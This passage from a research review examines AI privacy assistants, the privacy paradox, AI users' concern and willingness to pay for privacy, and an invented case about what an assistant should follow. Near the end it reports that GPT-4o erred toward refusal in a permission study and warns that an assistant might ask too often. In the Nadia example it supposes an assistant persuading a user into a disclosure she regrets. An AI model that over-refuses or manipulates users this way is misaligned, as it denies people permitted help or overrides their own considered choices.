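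| I would prefer to choose my settings with this tool | 62% | 48% |

Tailoring did better on every question, by 11 to 14 percentage points. Minkus and Memon don't report whether the differences are statistically significant. In a simple test on the published percentages, the differences for privacy and for preferring the tool are barely significant at the 5% level, and the other two fall just short of significance.

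Nearly three-quarters of participants (73%) thought that settings unrelated to their answers were appropriate for them. Popular settings do suit many people, but some participants may have assumed that recommendations following a personality quiz must fit. Users might accept an assistant's choices for the same reason if it claims to know them. Participants also only said whether they planned to use the settings, and the researchers didn't check whether they did.

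*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested a privacy assistant on people's own Android phones. The assistant asked a few questions about the apps on the phone, matched the user to a privacy profile and recommended permission settings, which the user could accept or reject. Users accepted 78.7% of the recommendations. The researchers then sent them a daily message about what their apps were doing, for example that certain apps had shared their location many times. Even so, users later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted, so they kept about 75% of all the recommendations.

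Inertia is probably only part of the reason people keep recommended settings. An earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), reports similar figures for 51 participants, who accepted 73.7% of recommendations and later changed 5.6% of the ones they had accepted. The same participants did change other permissions that the recommendations hadn't covered, so they were evidently willing to revise their settings but mostly saw no reason to revise the recommended ones.

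*It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), a news article from the researchers' university, reports that 49 of the 72 participants in the final study had the assistant and 23 didn't. At the end, those with the assistant were more comfortable with their privacy settings than those without it. This is some of the best evidence available, because comfort is close to satisfaction and these were real settings on real phones. But the comparison can't show whether people felt comfortable because the recommendations were good or simply because they had help. As MyPrivacy showed, people can find even generic advice fitting when it looks personal.

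It's also unclear how far the result applies to other people. Liu and colleagues built the profiles from the settings of 84 people who had unlocked full control of their phone's software. Their median age was 23, and 78 were men. More importantly, the assistant only gave advice. People who accept four out of five recommendations might be unhappy if the assistant applied all five without asking, because they would have rejected one of them.

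### How much involvement people want

How much people want to decide for themselves seems to depend on how often they would have to. *Decide Yourself or Delegate* (Marky, Stöver and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,126 people about assistants that handle requests for data from connected devices, including devices in other people's homes. Participants compared an assistant that notifies the user and leaves the decision to them, one that recommends a choice, and one that decides alone. In a general ranking, 41% put the recommending assistant first, 35% the notifying one, and 23% the one that decides alone, which 57.5% ranked last. Critics of the assistant that decides alone most often said they wanted to make conscious decisions themselves, while its supporters mentioned convenience and saving time.

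Participants then ranked the same assistants in 18 imaginary scenarios. These varied in the place (at home or in another household), the data (biometrics, consumer behaviour or whether somebody is present) and the number of requests (5, 25 or 100 a day). The researchers had sorted participants into privacy profiles by how much they knew about privacy and how motivated they were to protect it. With few requests, preferences differed between profiles, and highly motivated participants preferred notifications. With more than about one request an hour, participants in every profile preferred the assistant that decides alone.

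This large reversal doesn't show that people approve of the assistant's decisions, since they may only have wanted to escape 100 interruptions a day. No participant experienced the interruptions or saw what the assistant would have decided. Each participant also ranked the assistants in all 18 scenarios, which may have drawn attention to the number of requests. The survey didn't offer an assistant that hands control back only when it detects a risk, which many people might have preferred to all three.

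In *Investigating How Users Imagine Their Personal Privacy Assistant* (Stöver, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), 636 people designed an assistant for app permissions by choosing its features, its provider and how much it would involve them. They most wanted it to choose their privacy settings for them and to notify them when an app's access was harmful. Unlike the low-ranked assistant that decides alone, this one could combine automatic settings with warnings.

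Stöver and colleagues also found two groups of users, pragmatists and fundamentalists, who differed in age and privacy concern and wanted different levels of involvement. Both studies suggest that no single level of autonomy will satisfy everyone, though they aren't fully independent because Alina Stöver worked on both. Participants in the 2023 study preferred to teach the assistant their preferences through a questionnaire, which is often less accurate than having the assistant learn from their past decisions.

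### Conditions with broad and narrow support

Being able to refuse or change a choice has the broadest support. The students wanted to be able to do so before an email went out, the option to make exceptions removed the added threat in the Mundo experiment, and most people in the 2024 survey ranked an assistant without such an option last. Several people who tested PrivWeb felt safer because they could deny access. Only the Mundo experiment randomised this option by itself, and the effect it found was on perceived threat, so the effect on satisfaction has to be inferred.

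Low effort also matters in more than one study. People who found Mundo's settings easy to use were more satisfied with the network, and people in the 2024 survey gave up control when requests became too frequent. Control and low effort conflict if users must approve every action, but much less if they can step in when they want to. Most people who could make exceptions in Mundo never did. A sensible design would therefore let people correct the assistant easily and interrupt them only for actions they can't undo.

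The last part of that advice has the weakest support. It is plausible that people especially want to approve irreversible actions that others will see, and Robb's experience fits this, but the direct evidence is 20 students' reactions to one email. The finding that justifications lower satisfaction also comes from a single study. People whose expectations were confirmed tended to be more satisfied in two samples, but the same team collected both, and one had only 35 people.

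The evidence is mixed on whether people are more satisfied with choices that fit them better. Tailored Facebook settings seemed somewhat more appropriate than popular ones, and phone users kept nearly all the recommendations they had accepted. But Mundo's smart default fitted people better and did not improve how they felt. These studies all concern settings or advice, whereas the students had an AI agent act for them. Researchers would probably learn more about delegated decisions by repeating the students' email task with a few hundred people, and randomly assigning who sees a preview, than by running another survey of preferences.

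## Why do people's privacy choices differ from the attitudes they state?

Surveys of preferences also have an older weakness, known as the attitude-behaviour gap or privacy paradox. Someone may tell a researcher that privacy matters a lot to them, then give a shop their name and address to get a loyalty card. The gap is real and probably has several causes, but people who worry more about privacy do share slightly less on average.

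### The classic studies

In one of the first experiments, in 2000, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt had people shop online with an animated shopping assistant called Luci. The bot asked many personal questions that had little to do with the purchase, such as how photogenic the shopper was. Spiekermann later recalled that she tried to make participants more careful by having some of them sign a statement that an unnamed sponsor would receive their answers and could do whatever he wanted with them. Most had said beforehand that they were really concerned about privacy, but they still told Luci everything and left happily with "a mediocre product recommendation".

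Solove (2021) describes many studies in which people's privacy choices differ from their stated attitudes in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*. In one, people in Germany bought a DVD from one of two otherwise identical shops. One shop charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. Saving a euro can't be the whole explanation, because buyers showed no preference between the shops when the prices were equal, as Cofone (2026) points out in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*.

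The name "privacy paradox" caught on after a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne, which found that people disclosed more than they had said they would. Comparing intentions with behavior is a stricter test than the bot and DVD studies used, because an intention to disclose certain information is much closer to the act than a general worry about privacy.

The best evidence on causes comes from *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), whose results first circulated in 2017. The researchers ran an experiment during the rollout of digital wallets to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order in which they listed the wallets, and this affected which one students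 used, often against their stated privacy preferences. Few studies in this field combine real choices with random assignment, as this one does. But the incentive result concerns friends' data, and people may be more careful with their own.

### How large the gap is

People's privacy concerns predict some of their choices, although single experiments can suggest otherwise. In *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (2017), Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. More concerned people were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures, but concern did not predict whether people used social networks. The correlation between concern and sharing was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.07).

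A correlation this weak is easier to picture as percentages. Suppose researchers split people at the median by how concerned they are about privacy, and again by how much they protect it. The table shows what share of each concern group would be in the more protective half. That share depends on whether the correlation describes the two-way split or the detailed scores before the split. If it describes the detailed scores, and they follow a bell curve, the share for the more concerned half is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

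| Correlation between concern and protection | More and less concerned, if r describes the two-way split | More and less concerned, if r describes the detailed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 57% and 44% | 54% and 46% |
| 0.2 | 60% and 40% | 56% and 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% and 25% | 67% and 33% |

With a correlation of 0.2 between stated concern and behavior, an assistant that used only a user's stated concern to guess whether their privacy choices were more or less cautious than the median user's would be right 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A difference like this can still matter to a company with millions of users, but it is a poor basis for deciding what one of them wants.

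Researchers disagree about whether such a small relation counts as a paradox. A 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues found no significant direct effect of concern on disclosure, and they concluded that the paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, object that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is zero. Yu and colleagues also left out the indirect effect, in which concern changes what people intend to do and the intention changes what they do. The overall correlation in Yu and colleagues' data was −0.063, which is tiny but statistically significant.

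Dienlin and Sun propose treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The interval from Baruh and colleagues lies entirely outside this range, so by this standard there is no paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues overlaps it, so their result is inconclusive. This test is clearer than one based on statistical significance, but it makes the paradox easy to reject. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a split of about 52% against 48%, so the paradox could be rejected even if people's concerns made almost no difference to what they did.

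A correlation also measures only whether the people who worry most share least, not whether people share more than they want to. If everybody disclosed ten more facts than they intended, the correlation between intention and disclosure could still be perfect. The meta-analyses and the 2007 article therefore don't contradict each other, because more concerned people can share slightly less than others and still share more than they said they would.

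### Why people share more than they say they want to

People may share information they would rather keep private because they get something for it. Bauer and Schiffinger (2016) combined 38 studies of people disclosing personal information to a crowd online. Expected benefits and trust increased disclosure by more than concern and perceived risk reduced it. Somebody can therefore be sincerely worried about privacy and still post holiday photos. But the DVD buyers got no obvious benefit when the prices were equal.

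Another explanation is that people don't know what will happen to their data. Cofone, who teaches law at Oxford, contrasts this with the common view that people give in to temptation. Both explanations start from what economists call choice reversal. A person may prefer $100 now to $150 in a year, but prefer $150 in fifteen months to $100 in three months. The wait for the extra $50 is a year in both cases, so the reversal looks like weak will, but it can also be reasonable if the person doesn't know how reliable the payer is. A payer still in business after three months is more likely to be sound, so the following year seems less risky than a year that starts today. Similarly, people may put off protecting their data because they can't tell how likely or serious the harm is.

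The two explanations predict different behaviour. People who fear temptation should want to bind themselves in advance, while people who are uncertain should want to keep their options open until they know more. Cofone tested this in an online field experiment that offered people pre-commitment or flexibility in decisions about disclosing information, and the results favoured flexibility. He concludes that uncertainty explains most of the apparent inconsistency. This may go too far, because people who give in to temptation without foreseeing it also have no reason to bind themselves, so they might prefer flexibility too.

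Some evidence suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main cause. Athey and colleagues found that telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not stop them from going against their stated preferences, while reassuring but irrelevant information made people more willing to give up data. Solove describes a 2019 study in which participants with a technical background understood the risks of apps better than most people do, but still wouldn't pay for privacy. Cofone could reply that no notice can remove the uncertainty he means, since nobody knows today what a company will do with the data in ten years. That would save his explanation but weaken his case for more transparency.

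The evidence is stronger for effort and defaults. Athey and colleagues randomised the order of the wallets, so the order must have caused the difference in which wallets students adopted. This fits the Mundo experiment, in which people shared more when the network shared everything by default. A choice is weak evidence of what a person wants if the order of a list can change it.

People may also share data because they have given up on controlling it. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and they argue that companies encourage this feeling. Solove considers resignation rational, because nobody can read every policy, adjust every setting and foresee how thousands of organisations will combine their data. Some smart home users seemed resigned when they described data sharing as unavoidable.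 Behaviour alone is a poor measure of how common resignation is, because resigned and indifferent people both click "accept". If they were offered free protection that clearly worked, the resigned person would probably take it at once, while the indifferent one might not bother.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same person, who may be in a hurry, badly informed and resigned all at once. But they call for different responses from an assistant. It could save a hurried user the effort of changing settings, and it could tell a badly informed user where data goes, if it knows. If a user shares data because the benefit is worth it, the assistant has nothing to correct.

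### Is there a paradox at all?

Solove thinks all these explanations answer the wrong question, because attitudes and behaviour are about different things and need not match. An attitude to privacy is a general view about its value, while an act such as buying the cheaper DVD is a decision about the risk of giving certain data to a certain shop. A person can value privacy highly and think that this shop is unlikely to do anything harmful with a birth date. Commentators who assume that attitudes and behaviour ought to match fall into two groups. Some take behaviour as the true measure and conclude that people value privacy little, so the law should protect it less. Others think biases and manipulation distort behaviour, so the law should help people choose better.

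Solove adds that people who share data don't give up all their privacy. A customer who gives a shop their address still expects the shop not to publish it. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* takes up this idea in four vignette surveys, comparing how much consumers care about such norms with how much they care about the benefits of sharing and about security breaches. If people still expect some privacy after sharing data, researchers can't treat every disclosure as proof that someone doesn't care about privacy.

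Some evidence supports the distinction between general attitudes and specific acts. In data from Yu and colleagues, disclosure was more strongly related to perceived risk in a specific situation (−0.165) than to general concern (−0.063). But both relations are weak, and the figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The best reply to Solove is that the gap also appears when the attitude and the act are about the same thing. The 2007 article compared intentions to disclose with actual disclosure. *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior* (Norberg and Horne, 2007) likewise describes people who object to providing personal information and then disclose "this very same information for no apparent benefit". A study at the University of Madeira, which Solove cites, found little correlation between people's concern about privacy on Facebook and how much they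 posted there, or how many of their posts a large audience could see. This study compared concern about one site with many acts on that site, so it didn't judge people by a single purchase.

Solove is therefore right about much of the early research, but his argument doesn't remove the gap between people's stated attitudes and their behavior. It does undermine the conclusion that people who share their data don't value privacy, since people can fail to act on intentions they sincerely hold.

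Solove also argues that people can't manage their own privacy because the work never ends. He wrote this in 2021, before people could hand such work to an AI agent. An assistant could solve the problem of time by reading every policy and adjusting every setting, but it could predict how organisations will combine data in future only as far as the companies' policies allow. It would also have to know what its user wants, which is hard to find out when people's choices differ from the attitudes they state.

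### Concern and action among AI users

The same gap appears among people who use AI assistants. In June 2026, Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 US adults for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). Zou recruited them through Prolific and weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users. About 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations. But roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's provider trains its models on these conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

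Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used: using temporary chats, deleting the history, using memory controls, using the assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. With other factors held constant, people who knew the training policy had used 0.34 more measures than people who didn't. Each point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that protective behaviour follows knowledge rather than concern.

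That overstates the difference between knowledge and concern, because knowledge was recorded as yes or no, while concern was rated on five levels. In the same model, someone who rates their concern at 5 would use 0.5 more protective measures than someone who rates it at 2, which is a larger difference than the one for knowledge. Concern also varied too little to explain much about who acts, because four in five people gave it one of the top two ratings. And knowledge may be a result of action, since people who open the privacy settings to delete their history may learn about the training policy there. The whole model explains only 18% of the variation in how many protective measures people use.

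Athey and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt, because more information did not help. The kind of information may matter, though. A person who already worries about training may need to know that the provider does it and where to turn it off, and a general notice about trade-offs includes neither. A company could test this by telling a random half of its users about the setting and counting how many change it.

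### What people say they would pay

Zou also tried to put a price on privacy. Each person made six choices between two imaginary AI plans, and could also refuse both. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in three other features: whether humans review the conversations, whether the provider trains its models on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou assumed that people choose the plan with the higher utility, where

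utility = a × human review + b × training + c × sponsored answers + d × price + chance

The first three features are either present (1) or absent (0). The weights a to d are those that best explain people's choices. Dividing a by d gives the price difference that would offset human review, $11.20 a month. The model therefore predicts that people will split evenly between a $10 plan that allows human review and a $21.20 plan that doesn't.

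| Feature to avoid | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

People cared much more about humans reading their conversations than about their use in training models, although Zou notes that public debate focuses on training. This fits the earlier finding that the recipient matters more than the type of information. The values for human review and training also rose with the sensitivity of the task, as expected if people took the choices seriously.

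The order of the features is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because nobody had to pay. Zou describes the amounts as relative valuations, not market prices. An older Gmail survey that Solove describes suggests how much the method matters. Respondents rated Google's automated scanning of emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything to avoid it, and the median among those who would was $15 a year. In Zou's experiment, avoiding training, which also involves automated use of people's words, was worth about $36 a year. The practices and samples differ, but people may also find it easier to choose a higher-priced hypothetical plan than to name a sum they would pay.

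Zou also left out the cases where people refused both plans. They may have disliked the price, or may not have wanted any assistant that uses their data in these ways. The $11.20 is therefore an average for people who would choose one of the plans, and it does not show whether anyone would refuse human review at any price.

People also put a higher price on privacy when asked what they would accept to give it up than when asked what they would pay to keep it. Cofone cites an experiment in which people wanted more than five times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. For other goods, the ratio is typically about three. In another survey he cites, most people in one group wouldn't pay a dollar to avoid advertising based on their behaviour, while most in another group wouldn't accept a dollar to allow it. Zou asked about paying for protection,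 so if the plans had instead been private by default and offered a discount for human review, people might have asked for much more than $11.20.

These figures could help a company decide which protection to offer first. They aren't a basis for deciding when an assistant should disclose something, because a person who wouldn't pay $3 a month to keep their data out of training hasn't agreed to any particular use of it.

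### Intended and actual disclosure to AI

Most research on AI users compares the attitudes people state with the behaviour they report. Flemings and Annavaram note that two of the surveys in their benchmark had already found a gap between the two. One survey was about Chinese users who consult language models on their health, and the other asked people how often they share different kinds of personal data with chatbots. "Behaviour" in the benchmark means what people reported in a questionnaire, not what they typed into a chatbot. People may misremember how often they share something or may not want to admit it, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

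Privacy choices about health seem especially hard to predict. The researchers tested four leading models on the five surveys, and all four did worst on the health consultations, whatever information they had about the person. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that decisions about health are more complex and have higher stakes. Somebody with a worrying symptom may have strong reasons both to hide it and to describe it in full, and their general attitude to privacy doesn't show which they will do.

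In a master's thesis, *Research on Intention versus Actual disclosure through dual process of privacy decision-making*, Ravomanana Lan Yon Sue (2022) surveyed 109 people and examined their intended and actual disclosure to AI assistants separately. Weighing concerns against benefits was more closely related to what people intended to disclose than to what they disclosed. Actual disclosure depended on intention, but also on how long people had used the assistant and on information about its privacy protection. If this is right, people could share more over the years because they are used to their assistant, without ever deciding to. But the sample is small and the thesis is about voice assistants from before the current generation of AI, so the results are only a reason to study the question further.

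A better study would ask people what they are willing to tell an assistant, then record what they tell it over the following weeks. It would need participants' consent and a way to count sensitive details without anyone reading the conversations.

### What should an assistant follow?

The gap between people's stated attitudes and their choices leaves the designer of an assistant with a difficult decision. The assistant could follow what people say, what they have done, what they endorse on reflection, or what social norms require, and these will often differ.

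In an invented example, Nadia sees a therapist and needs next Thursday afternoon off. Months ago, she told her AI assistant never to share health information with anyone at work. Since then, she has written to her manager about two other medical appointments and said what they were for. Now her manager asks why she needs the afternoon off, and the assistant is handling her messages.

If the assistant follows Nadia's instruction, it will answer that she needs the time for personal reasons. The main argument for following it is that she wrote it for exactly this purpose. She can check whether the assistant obeyed it, and change it if she doesn't like the result. The loss of trust in the group chat experiment suggests that people also care about being obeyed. But people can't foresee every case when they write an instruction. Nadia's employer may give paid leave only for medical appointments,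 so the vague answer could cost her half a day's pay. She would probably have made an exception if she had thought of it. An assistant that follows stated preferences will tend to apply general instructions to cases the person never had in mind. Some people's stated preferences also contradict their own choices from the start.

An assistant that learns from Nadia's past messages would tell the manager about the therapist. It would have some grounds for doing so. Her messages were about a particular recipient and a particular kind of information, and she accepted the consequences of sending them. Past decisions also tend to predict new ones better than general attitudes do. However, the assistant can't see why she sent the messages. The manager may have pressed her for a reason, or she may have been in a hurry and regretted it afterwards. If the order of a list could change which wallet students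 used, a record of past choices will contain many that people made for reasons unrelated to privacy. The assistant would turn these lapses into a policy, and its own message about the therapist would become the third in the record, adding to the evidence for that policy.

The assistant could instead ask Nadia to reflect by showing her a draft, pointing out what it reveals, and mentioning the rule about paid leave. She could then weigh half a day's pay against her privacy, a choice the assistant can't infer from her instruction or old messages. Reflection can correct ignorance and haste, two of the most likely causes of the gap. But the assistant may itself produce the agreement it is looking for. If it adds that openness about therapy builds trust with managers, Nadia may be convinced at first and regret it later. The app permission study couldn't rule out this kind of persuasion. Asking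 also takes the user's time, so a company may prefer to have the assistant predict what Nadia would endorse. The assistant would have to base that prediction on her instruction and messages, which would bring back the errors of both.

Finally, the assistant could follow the norm. In many workplaces, an employee tells the manager that they have a medical appointment and doesn't say what it is for. That answer might satisfy the employer's rule and keep the therapist private, so here the norm works better than Nadia's instruction or her habits. Norms also work from the first day, when the assistant knows nothing about its user, and they protect other people whose data is in the user's mailbox. Contextual integrity gives designers a way to describe them. But norms are made for the usual case, so an assistant that follows them will fail people whose circumstances are unusual, and those people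 often have the most to lose. If Nadia's manager has treated colleagues with health problems badly, even "a medical appointment" could harm her, and this may be why she wrote her instruction.

There is a good case for treating these signals differently. An explicit "never" should hold until Nadia lifts it, because a disclosure can't be undone and she may have reasons she hasn't explained. Her past behaviour should not override it, but could guide the assistant on minor matters where she has given no instruction, such as whether to share her free hours with colleagues. The assistant could use norms when it has neither to go on, and also to limit what it reveals about other people, even if Nadia would allow more. When following an instruction seems likely to harm her interests, the assistant should check with her, showing her a neutral draft without arguing for sending it. In this case it would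 ask her before answering, since the manager can probably wait an hour.

Such an assistant might be too cautious and ask too often. GPT-4o already erred on the side of refusal in the permission study. If what people say and what they usually do conflict as often as research on the gap suggests, the questions could become as tiresome as the permission prompts they were meant to replace. The number of questions would depend on how often the four signals conflict over the same decision. The permission study collected a version of all four, so repeating it with real permissions would give designers a much better idea of how many questions to expect.
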